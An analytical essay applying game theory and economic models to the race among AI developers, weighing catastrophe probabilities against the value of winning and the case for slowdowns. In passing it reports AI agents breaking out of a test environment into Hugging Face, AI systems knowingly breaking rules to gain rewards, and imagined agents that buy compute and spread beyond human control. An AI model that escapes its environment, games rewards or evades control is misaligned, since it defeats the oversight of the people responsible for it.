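The argument requires research to speed up and the leader to do something irreversible with its lead. If two developers follow the same path three months apart, and AI capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every six months, the leader's model is 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every month, it is eight times as capable. The follower still reaches each level three months later, so the lead isn't yet permanent. It becomes permanent only if the leader uses those months to shut the follower out, for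 instance by taking its customers, buying the chips it needs or, in the most extreme scenarios, sabotaging its work.

There is good evidence that research has sped up. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. OpenAI has published figures for how well its models predict the next word of a text before it trains them in specific skills. Parekh calculates from these figures that the models' predictions improved about five times as much in 2026 as in the previous three years together. This doesn't show that AI systems doing research caused the improvement, since OpenAI was also using more computing power.

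The evidence that faster research makes leads last longer is much weaker. While progress was accelerating, OpenAI and Anthropic stayed level with each other on Epoch's index, Google nearly caught up with them, and Moonshot AI's lag at release fell from 95 days to 64. Amodei says that self-improvement is starting across the industry. If all the leading developers get automated researchers within weeks of each other, they may all advance faster without changing their order.

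AI can't yet do the whole job, either. In October no model reliably met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own work, and in November the top two models on Epoch's index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both failed to meet its standard for employees. The models tested in October were good at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results, which a self-improving AI would have to do well. But they had one attempt at each task and no human help, while AI companies use models alongside human researchers. A model can speed up research a great deal without being able to replace anyone. The leader's researchers, human or not, would also need computing power for their experiments, and rivals have large amounts of it too.

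The case against a permanent lead relies on evidence from released models, which is its main weakness. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and OpenAI's figures include an unreleased model that predicts better than any it sells. A developer whose AI was speeding up its research might well keep that AI to itself. Rivals could then no longer learn from its outputs, and public rankings would show a close race until the developer revealed its lead.

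### How large is T − R?

If leads stay short, T − R, the gain from breaking an agreement to hold back, is a few months of extra profit. The advantage lasts until the other developers notice and then catch up. Suppose each step takes three months. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $1.6 billion a month more than OpenAI, and by November the gap was about $0.9 billion a month. Over six months, gaps of that size add up to between $5 billion and $10 billion. Investors valued each company at about $1.2 trillion in November, so the gain would be less than 1 percent of a developer's value.

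This estimate of T − R is crude. Counting revenue instead of profit makes it too large, while using a gap between two companies that were both racing and had similar models makes it too small. If one company raced while the others paused, it could pull much further ahead than any company did in 2026, and rivals that had slowed down might need more than three months to regain their pace. Even if the gain were five times as large, it would be only about 2 to 4 percent of the company's value.

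Even a small chance that a lead will be permanent makes it much more valuable. If a permanent lead would double the company's value, a 1 percent chance of one is worth $12 billion, more than the developer would expect to earn from a six-month lead. A 10 percent chance is worth $120 billion. The temptation to cheat on a slowdown is therefore modest for a chief executive who expects the next lead to be temporary, like previous ones, but enormous for one who thinks it might be permanent. Because the temptation depends on what developers believe, it can be large even if no lead would prove permanent.

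## How likely must catastrophe be before racing stops paying?

A developer that races while its rivals hold back may gain customers, money and perhaps a permanent lead, but these are worthless to it if its AI kills everyone. This is the main challenge to T > R. If the danger is great enough, a developer that knew its rivals had stopped would want to stop too, and AI development would be a stag hunt.

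The August 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out how likely catastrophe must be before racing stops being worthwhile. It replies to people such as Hunter Ash, who argued earlier that year that AI has no equivalent of nuclear deterrence. A country can build nuclear weapons and never fire them, but Ash wrote that if superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics fear, building it is the same as firing it. A side that holds back has nothing to retaliate with if the other side secretly builds it. Ash thought deterrence would fail unless P(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, was "well north of 50%".

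### The threshold

In the essay's model, two developers each decide whether to build superintelligence. A developer gets W if it wins the race with safe AI and L if its rival does. L is usually negative, because the winner could use its AI to take things from the loser. With probability q, the winner loses control of its AI and both developers lose D. The first superintelligence determines the outcome, because it can defeat or prevent any later one. If neither developer builds one, nothing changes and both get 0.

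The four payoffs are then:

- T = (1 − q)W − qD
- R = 0
- P = (1 − q)(W + L)/2 − qD
- S = (1 − q)L − qD

P contains the average of W and L because each of two racers has an even chance of winning. Racing alone beats mutual restraint if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which is the same as

q < W/(W + D).

Suppose that W is 10, L is −10 and D is 90. The threshold is 10/(10 + 90), or 10 percent.

| | q = 5 percent | q = 15 percent |
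|---|---|---|
| T | 5 | −5 |
| R | 0 | 0 |
| P | −4.5 | −13.5 |
| S | −14 | −22 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

Ash's figure of 50 percent is right only if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The essay treats a ratio of nine to one as conservative, since a catastrophe would mean that humans completely lost control of the future and probably died out.

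The same reasoning applies to the first atomic bomb. Scientists once seriously feared that it might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Calculations before the test showed that the risk was small. If the risk had been large enough, no country would have wanted the bomb, even as the only country to have one.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had used a similar argument years earlier in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She started with an ordinary arms race in which building weapons costs 1 and a side with more weapons takes 10 from the other. She then imagined a "suicide race", in which everyone loses 10 if anyone builds, and a race in which that loss happens half the time.

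| | Arms race | Suicide race | Catastrophe half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| S | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, and the third game is a stag hunt. With Grace's numbers, racing alone stops being worthwhile when q passes 45 percent. Above 90 percent, building isn't worthwhile even against a rival that builds. Her first threshold is so much higher than 10 percent because a catastrophe in her game is no worse than losing to a rival. She says she made the numbers up and that extinction would be far worse than her game assumes. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, also finds a hidden assumption in the usual prisoner's dilemma argument about how bad losing control would be.

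### Why the threshold ignores the cost of losing

The threshold doesn't depend on L, the payoff if the rival wins, even though people who defend racing often stress how terrible it would be if someone worse won. T and R both apply when the rival holds back, and a rival that builds nothing can't win. If L fell from −10 to −50, the threshold would still be 10 percent.

Fear of losing does make an agreement harder to start, because a developer that fears losing more must be more confident that its rival will hold back before it will do the same. With q at 15 percent, it must be at least 63 percent confident when L is −10 and at least 84 percent confident when L is −50.

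The required confidence also depends on how far q is above the threshold. With L back at −10, a developer would need to be 90 percent confident if q were 11 percent, but only 33 percent if q were 25 percent. A small doubt about the rival is therefore enough to restart the race when q is just above the threshold.

In this model, if a rival is sure to race, racing is better than holding back unless catastrophe is certain. P is greater than S by (1 − q)(W − L)/2, which is positive whenever q is below 1. This result relies on the assumption that two racers are no more dangerous than one.

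Grace also doubted P > S. In one of her models, each developer divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of its safety work also benefits its rival. In her example, the rival cares only about speed, and unsafe AI has just a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The developer still does best by putting all its effort into safety, because this makes the rival's victory much safer, even though the developer then has no chance of winning. This result holds only if the rival uses the safety work it receives, and Grace presents the model as rough.

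### What leaders and researchers think

Several people who run AI companies or work on AI safety have published estimates to compare with the threshold. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok, has given a range of 10 to 20 percent (Shontell, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, 2026).

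Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, said in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction within a decade was over 10 percent. He added that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In October, former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner put the ten-year risk at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within three decades. The median researcher in Grace's 2022 survey gave 5 to 10 percent.

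Altman called the odds of AI wiping out humanity "very low" on July 30, 2026, but refused to give even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). He sounded more worried five weeks later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. "We are just sailing in unknown waters," he said in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

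Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune in August that the probability of catastrophe was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. Demis Hassabis, the company's chairman, has called it "definitely non-zero" and probably non-negligible. According to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), he still opposes current proposals to regulate AI because he thinks bad regulation would do more harm than none.

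Which game a developer is in depends on how the developer compares D with W, as well as on q. For each estimate of q, the table shows how bad a catastrophe would have to be for the game to be a stag hunt.

| q | D must be more than | People who have given this figure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 19 times W | The median researcher in 2022, at the low end |
| 10 percent | 9 times W | Hubinger, as a minimum; Hinton and Musk, at the low end |
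| 20 percent | 4 times W | Hinton and Musk, at the high end |
| 25 percent | 3 times W | Amodei |
| 33 percent | 2 times W | Turner |

If extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, most of these people should prefer that nobody build superintelligence to building it alone. But the estimates are weak evidence. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports. People also mean different things by catastrophe. Amodei's figure covers extinction, misuse and threats to the systems society depends on, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*. Leading developers might not prevent all of these harms by stopping.

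Most of the published figures are also estimates of something other than the model's q, the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence. Hubinger's 10 percent estimate covers the next decade, including the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence in that time. If he thought there was an even chance of that, and that all the danger came from superintelligence, his estimate would imply a q of at least 20 percent.

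Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, has come closer to estimating q. He expects humans to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and says most people could then die, according to Axios. If losing control counts as the catastrophe, that puts q above one half. He also sees a "meaningful risk" of this "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

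### A slowdown is not a ban

In the essay's model, restraint means never building superintelligence. Under the pacing that Amodei and others called for in 2026, somebody would probably still build superintelligence, and some danger would remain.

Suppose two developers agree to go slowly. Each has an even chance of finishing first, and the slower pace lowers the risk of catastrophe to 5 percent. If one of them breaks the agreement, it is certain to finish first, but the risk rises to q. With W, L and D at 10, −10 and 90, mutual restraint now has an expected payoff of −4.5 instead of 0. Racing alone has a higher expected payoff as long as q is below 14.5 percent. A developer comparing the two has to consider how much risk racing adds, because it faces a 5 percent risk even if both go slowly.

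The payoff from losing matters again, because a developer that goes slowly may lose to a rival that goes equally slowly. If L is −50, the payoff from mutual restraint is −23.5 and the threshold rises to 33.5 percent. A developer that put q at 25 percent would then keep to a ban but break an agreement to slow down.

Developers could narrow the gap between winning and losing by agreeing to share the gains. If L rose to 0, so that losing did a developer no harm, the threshold for breaking the slowdown would fall to just under 10 percent. A promise to share the winner's gains could therefore partly substitute for a penalty.

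### How much is winning worth?

A leader might value winning far more than the example assumes. With D still at 90, the threshold rises to 25 percent if W is 30 and to 50 percent if W is 90. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that W could even exceed D, because the winner might shape the whole future by its own values. The commenter adds that safe superintelligence might let people alive today escape ageing. Grace had noticed this motive among people who worry about AI risk, some of whom fear dying just before a utopia begins.

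A 60-year-old chief executive who cares only about living longer might expect 25 more years without superintelligence, and an additional 225 with it if it is safe. For him W is 225 and D is 25, so he would take a 90 percent risk of catastrophe rather than accept a permanent ban.

His choice would be very different if the alternative were a delay that made superintelligence safe. Suppose he had a 5 percent chance of dying before the delay ended. He would then refuse to race if q were above about 4.5 percent, because he would probably get his extra years anyway, whichever company won. So even a very selfish leader may have good reason to support a slowdown if he believes it would work.

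The threshold is different if only money counts. A catastrophe can't cost shareholders more than their shares are worth. If a permanent lead would double a company's value, then W equals D for an investor who looks only at the share price, and the threshold is 50 percent. Axios notes that leading AI companies are under pressure from shareholders and investors to build fast. Altman told Shontell that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he had to pause or stop development. If he means this, his own payoffs matter more than his investors'.

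The argument against T > R is strongest for extinction, because a chief executive would die like everyone else. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for instance, call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people. Most executives would survive an event that killed 100 million. They might lose their companies and reputations, but most of the harm would fall on other people, so D could be much smaller for them than for the world. Grace suggested in a 2023 article for Time that people may also value the prize differently. Most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might care a great deal.

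Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning is worth as much as supporters of racing believe. They question whether a slight lead would let one state dominate another. A state might need AI far more advanced than its rival's, and the rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project before the state got that far ahead.

AI that rapidly improved itself might create such a large lead, but they argue that such rapid progress would also make losing control easier. Katzke and Futerman make the same connection. This matters for companies too, because W and q may rise together. If the prospect of a permanent lead tripled W to 30, the threshold would rise from 10 to 25 percent. But if the same rapid progress raised q from 5 to 30 percent, racing alone would no longer be worthwhile.

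Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get a stag hunt in a different way in their payoff tables. They first lower T to equal R, then raise R from 3 to 5 because they think cooperation and deterrence can reduce the risks. The resulting payoffs are T = 3, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. They tell readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers.

In their tables, they lower P but not T for the added danger of catastrophe, although a developer that races alone can lose control of its AI too. If they had also taken 1 off T, it would have fallen to 2, below R, and they would have had a stag hunt without raising R. They could reply that a lone racer has more time for safety because nobody is close behind it. They do argue that speed itself is dangerous, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next replaces it.

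They take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to, because they think no rival is ever certain to race and that a state's holding back makes its rival less likely to do so. In 2025 they argued that the world was not yet in a race to AGI, because governments were investing little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries. This argument is much less reassuring about companies, whose leaders openly say they are competing.

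### The most optimistic developer

So far both developers have agreed about q, but a developer may think its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Writing in Time, Grace compared this to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person knows that sprinting may break the ice, but thinks, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob".

Suppose each of two developers thinks its own AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 20 percent chance. With W, L and D at 10, −10 and 90, each expects 5 from racing alone, so neither would keep to a ban. Each also expects −26 from holding back while the other races, compared with −14 if it thought its rival were as careful as itself. If the true risk is 12.5 percent for both, racing alone is actually worth −2.5, and neither would want to do it if it knew the true risk. Their overconfidence makes a stag hunt look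 to both of them like a prisoner's dilemma.

Anthropic reasoned similarly when it dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that the least careful developers would set the pace if it stopped. Some rivals may be more dangerous, but that doesn't make Anthropic's own AI safe enough to be worth building. Hubinger's remark that the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence suggests that its AI might not be.

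Disagreement about q also gives the most optimistic developer the most influence. Suppose five developers estimate q at 5, 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent, and the threshold is 10 percent. The average estimate is 19 percent, and four of the five would hold back if everyone else did. The developer with the 5 percent estimate would race anyway. If the others knew it was sure to race, they would race too.

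Something like this could happen between OpenAI and Anthropic. If Altman's "very low" meant less than 10 percent, and he valued winning and catastrophe as in the example, OpenAI would race even if everyone else stopped. Anthropic would then race too, although its chief executive put the danger at 25 percent. Altman's later remarks suggest he may now be less optimistic.

Companies are racing, but that doesn't show that racing is in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares them to cities each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether it contains treasure or soldiers. We need to know what a developer believes about q to predict what it will do, and the true value of q to judge whether it is making a mistake.

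If developers race because they underestimate q, better evidence could persuade them to stop without a penalty. Grace notes that nobody has to enforce a ban on eating sand, because people know it is bad for them. But evidence would not stop a developer that understood the danger and valued winning enough to accept it.

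## How much does one developer's racing add to the shared risk?

A developer that is sure its rival will race still has to decide whether to race too. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that a second racer adds no danger, because only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Racing is then better for the developer than holding back (P > S) unless catastrophe is certain. But if a second racer adds enough danger, even a selfish developer does better to let its rival race alone.

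### One racer or two

Let q1 be the probability of catastrophe if one developer races, and q2 the probability if both do. The payoffs become:

- T = (1 − q1)W − q1D
- R = 0
- P = (1 − q2)(W + L)/2 − q2D
- S = (1 − q1)L − q1D

Suppose again that W is 10, L is −10 and D is 90, and that q1 is 5 percent. A developer that holds back while its rival races gets 0.95 × (−10) − 0.05 × 90, which is −14. If it races too, winning and losing are equally likely, so their payoffs cancel out and it gets −90 × q2. Racing is therefore the better reply only if q2 is below 14/90, or about 15.6 percent.

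| | q1 = 5%, q2 = 12% | q1 = 5%, q2 = 20% | q1 = 15%, q2 = 20% | q1 = 15%, q2 = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 5 | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | −10.8 | −18 | −18 | −27 |
| S | −14 | −14 | −22 | −22 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | Restraint is dominant |

In the last column the dilemma disappears, because holding back is better for a developer whether or not its rival races. In a comment below *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, its author grants that this can happen over a range of probabilities if a loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe.

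In chicken and in the stag hunt, a developer's best choice depends on how likely its rival is to race. With the numbers in the table, the threshold happens to be 56 percent in both games. If a developer thinks its rival is more likely than that to race, it should hold back in chicken and race in the stag hunt. So the belief that a rival won't stop is a reason to race only if one more racer adds little danger.

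The payoff from losing, L, matters here, although it did not affect the threshold for racing alone. If L were −50, racing would be the better reply until q2 reached about 46 percent. If the winner shared its gains so that losing did not harm a developer, that limit would fall to 10 percent.

A developer can also gain by racing while making everyone less safe. With q1 at 5 percent and q2 at 12 percent, joining the race improves its payoff from −14 to −10.8 and raises the risk for everyone by seven percentage points. Most people outside the two companies bear that extra risk and gain little if one company wins instead of the other. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on others and that the person causing it leaves out of the calculation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes the reverse case, in which a developer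 that slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself while society at large gets the benefit.

### "Someone will build it anyway"

People who oppose a pause often argue that it would achieve nothing. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," a US Treasury official said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Anthropic has made a milder argument about companies, saying that a pause by one developer would change who leads the field without creating the wider deliberation needed (Quartz, 2026).

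The close race of 2026 supports this argument. By the autumn, the best released models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were at most about six weeks apart. If one of the three had stopped, another would probably have reached the same capabilities within weeks.

Two formal models assume that a second racer at the same level adds no risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh make the danger depend on how far the more advanced firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research progresses. The other firm's capability doesn't affect the danger until that firm takes the lead. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model disaster as crossing an unknown threshold. Once the leader has safely reached some level of technology, a follower can reach it without new risk.

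On this view, a developer's contribution depends on its position. One that is behind can catch up without adding danger. If two are tied for the lead, the frontier would advance just as fast if one of them dropped out. But a developer with a six-month lead brings the danger forward by up to six months, leaving that much less time for safety research.

The argument also assumes that the rival's pace is fixed. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the rival wants to avoid a disaster too, so a firm that pauses can sometimes count on the rival to slow down. If the danger is high enough, perpetual racing can't be an equilibrium in that model.

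If the rival would carry on at full speed, q1 is above zero, but q2 may still be higher than q1, because two hurried developers may build the same technology less safely than one. A developer's contribution can also be small even when the combined risk is large. For example, five equally advanced developers might each be right that stopping alone would change almost nothing, even if stopping together would remove the danger.

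### Less time and more places to fail

A developer racing alone can use some of its lead for safety work, but a developer with a rival weeks behind may lose first place by doing so. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), which models competing states, finds that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability and drastically reduce safety when they learn they are close. A second racer may therefore be most dangerous when it is level with the leader, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's models treat it as harmless in that case.

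After ChatGPT launched, Google planned to shorten its reviews of potential harms, which is some evidence that a rival can lead a developer to lower its standards. But that was a race to release chatbots, and the mistakes Google risked were far from catastrophic.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume that racing means prioritizing being first over reducing risk, and conclude that racing raises the risk of catastrophe. That conclusion is almost true by definition, and it applies to a lone racer too. To show that q2 is above q1, one also has to show that a second racer makes the first more careless or adds dangers of its own. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) later came closer to this in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, where they warn that states competing to be first could start a race to the bottom in both safety practices and regulation.

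A second developer that races adds a second possible source of catastrophe. Suppose each developer's AI has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. This is nearly double the risk from one developer but still well below the limit of 15.6 percent, so racing remains the better response. Holding back would be better only if the second racer roughly tripled the risk, for instance by also making both developers hurry.

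It is uncertain whether a loser's AI can do so much harm. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that a race is more dangerous the more the eventual loser's safety matters compared with the winner's. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test environment, before anyone had won the race, which suggests that the loser's safety matters for at least some accidents. Axios reported that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has imagined agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. Such agents could escape from a company in third place as easily as from the leader.

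Rendall and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, about the summer's incidents as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of rewards. A losing developer's AI can also cause harm if people misuse it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that society might prevent misuse for a while but suffer it later, when the technology or the people using it have changed.

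None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and they don't show what would happen after someone built superintelligence. If the first superintelligence could stop every later one, the losers' carelessness would matter only during the race.

### "Better us than them"

One more racer could also make the world safer if it is careful and a careless developer would lead without it. Anthropic relied on this argument when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It wrote that a responsible developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. According to Dawn, Anthropic warned again in June 2026 that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers carried on.

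When one developer is more careful than the other, the risk of catastrophe can be lower if both race (q2) than if only the careless one does (q1). Suppose the careful developer's AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 20 percent chance. If the careful developer holds back, the risk is 20 percent. If both race with equal chances of winning, and only the winner's AI matters, the risk is the average of the two, 12.5 percent.

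But a race may also make both developers hurry. If hurrying added more than 7.5 percentage points to the risk, the careful developer would make the world more dangerous by joining. It would still have a selfish reason to race until q2 reached about 29 percent, because it would expect a payoff of −26 from holding back. So if q2 were between 20 and 29 percent, a developer that said "better us than them" would be acting in its own interest while making everyone less safe.

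The argument also requires the careful developer to prevent the careless one from finishing, not just finish before it. If the careful developer's AI had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the careless developer finished second with an AI that still had a 20 percent chance, the total risk would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.8, or 24 percent. The careful developer would have added four points by racing. No AI company's lead has yet kept its main rivals from catching up, so whether the careful developer could stop the careless one depends on what a future superintelligence could do.

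A careful developer might also make its rivals more careful. GovAI reports that since Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023, 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, and that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on these policies. This is the best evidence that a company near the frontier can reduce the risk from others, although a written policy doesn't always make a company safer.

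The fact that other companies copied Anthropic's policy is weaker evidence that Anthropic has to race, because the policy included a commitment to pause. Anthropic has since dropped that commitment, and GovAI fears that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own. It also thinks an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted action on the collective problem. A developer can therefore also influence others by holding back.

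Developers are poor judges of their own effect on the risk. An escape clause in Anthropic's earlier policy let the company lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. GovAI notes that using the clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk, even when that was false. Any company that justifies racing by comparing itself with its rivals has the same incentive.

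### How the externality speeds up a race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much faster developers go when they compete than under a common rule. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research, chooses what share to use for making its AI more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

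The model represents danger as a hazard, which is the rate of catastrophe at a given moment. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up over a year to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the value of all developers.

Slower development gives safety research more time, but it also means spending more months with AI that is already dangerous. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been, and a delay reduces risk on balance. Gan measures this benefit by how much the industry's cumulative hazard falls if development takes a month longer.

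A developer compares this benefit with what the delay costs it, which depends on three quantities besides the number of developers, N:

- r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction by which a developer values a payoff less for each month it has to wait. Gan uses 0.25 percent.
- κ measures how much the commercial prize depends on finishing early. Gan sets it at 0.075 a month, so a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
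- π is the prize as a share of the industry's total value at the end. The remaining value goes to the developers equally, whoever wins the prize. Gan uses one half.

The calculation then goes as follows.

1. Suppose one developer speeds up enough to finish a month sooner. Its project carries one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the danger to every developer rises by one Nth of what it would if they all sped up.
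2. The other developers suffer the same increase, but the one that sped up ignores their loss. It counts only one Nth of the total harm to the developers. Gan calls this the hazard externality.
3. The developer keeps the whole gain from finishing sooner. It gains r by waiting a month less, and κ(N − 1)π/N from a better chance of the prize.
4. It stops speeding up when one Nth of the benefit of a month's delay equals this gain. Multiplying both sides by N shows that it will accept another month of delay only if this reduces the industry's hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π.
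5. Under a common rule, all the developers finish later together. Nobody's chance of the prize changes, and together they count all of the hazard. They accept another month of delay if it reduces the hazard by at least r.

With three developers, Nr is 0.75 percent a month and κ(N − 1)π is 7.5 percent. A racing developer therefore demands a hazard reduction of about 8.3 percent for each month of delay, 33 times the 0.25 percent needed under a common rule.

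| Three developers | Hazard reduction required per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Time taken | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 percent | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Racing, but finishing early doesn't help win the prize | 0.75 percent | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| Common rule | 0.25 percent | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

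The common rule that would be best for the developers themselves almost stops capability research, even though it leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to the public. It also leaves out what customers would lose by waiting for better AI. If the rule could delay development by at most 12 months, development under the best version would take 30 months and leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

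The prize and the externality reinforce each other. If developers competed for the prize but each fully counted the hazard it added, the probability of catastrophe would be 33 percent. The probability is far higher in the full race, where each developer counts only a third of the harm and so will take three times as much risk for the same gain.

### When one developer holds back in Gan's model

Suppose one of the three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, as the common rule would require. The other two cut theirs only from 50 percent to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction from the common rule.

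The third developer adds 18 percentage points to the risk by racing. By Gan's formulas, about 14 of these come from its own project and the other four from its effect on its rivals' speed. It still has a reason to race, because holding back this far would lower its payoff by about a fifth, even after counting its better chance of avoiding a catastrophe. In the notation used here, P is greater than S.

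The developer would lose much less from a smaller cut. If it used only 10 percent of its computing power for research, it would finish only about ten months later than if it had raced, because in the model quadrupling the computing power only doubles the pace of research. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 68 percent, and the developer's expected payoff would hardly change. A developer that would lose too much from a near-total halt may therefore still be able to slow down considerably while losing little.

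The size of these effects depends on Gan's choice to assign each of the three projects a third of the hazard. A developer that almost stops therefore removes almost a third of it, even if the other two are still racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, if three developers are tied, one could stop without reducing the danger at all, unless its rivals slowed down in response. Gan says his equal split isn't an estimate of how much danger another real project adds, so his figure of 18 points can't settle the dispute about whether someone else would build the AI anyway.

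In the model, faster racing also offsets part of the benefit of a careful developer's safety research. If that research made everyone's safety work 25 percent more productive and developers kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But developers would respond to the lower danger by racing faster, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent.

Both reasons for racing would disappear if every developer published its findings about capabilities immediately. No developer could get ahead, and each would take into account all the hazard it added, because its research would advance everyone's AI. Developers would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Immediate publication is a stricter condition than releasing an open-weight model, which can come out months after the research behind it. Gan notes that such delays, private research and access by foreign rivals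 would all weaken the effect.

### What Gan's numbers rest on

Gan's inputs come from a scenario, not from measurements of real companies. The 18 months and the 75 percent are from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research, and chooses κ to produce that result. The 8.3 percent is the benefit of a month's delay at that assumed pace, so it isn't evidence that real companies would refuse a delay that reduced the hazard by, say, 5 percent.

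In the model, impatience and the hazard externality alone would make companies refuse only delays worth less than 0.75 percent a month. If companies raced this fast in such a dangerous situation, something else, such as a large prize for finishing early, would have to explain why they refused more valuable delays.

The gap between racing and a common rule is smaller when there is less danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a racing developer will delay by a month only if that reduces the hazard by at least 1.7 percent, about seven times the reduction required under a common rule. The rule then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 3.8 percent. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes developers choose the assumed pace, because impatience and the externality alone would make them go faster.

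Gan also leaves out the revenue developers earn along the way and assumes that each keeps the same research share throughout. A real developer could watch its rivals and change its pace, so how much it would lose by holding back alone would depend partly on whether it could speed up again in time.

### Does adding more developers make the race more dangerous?

In Gan's baseline, two racing developers use 11 percent of their computing power for capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. With four or five developers, they use 95 percent and face an 81 percent chance. They race harder because each counts a smaller share of the harm and has more rivals from whom it could take the prize. Gan assumes here that the total hazard at a given pace stays the same however many developers there are. When he instead gives each project a fixed hazard of its own, developers don't always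 race harder as their number grows, but the total risk still rises with each one added, up to the five he tested.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model. Each firm divides its resources between safety and speed, and spending more on speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first. If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts more of them towards speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

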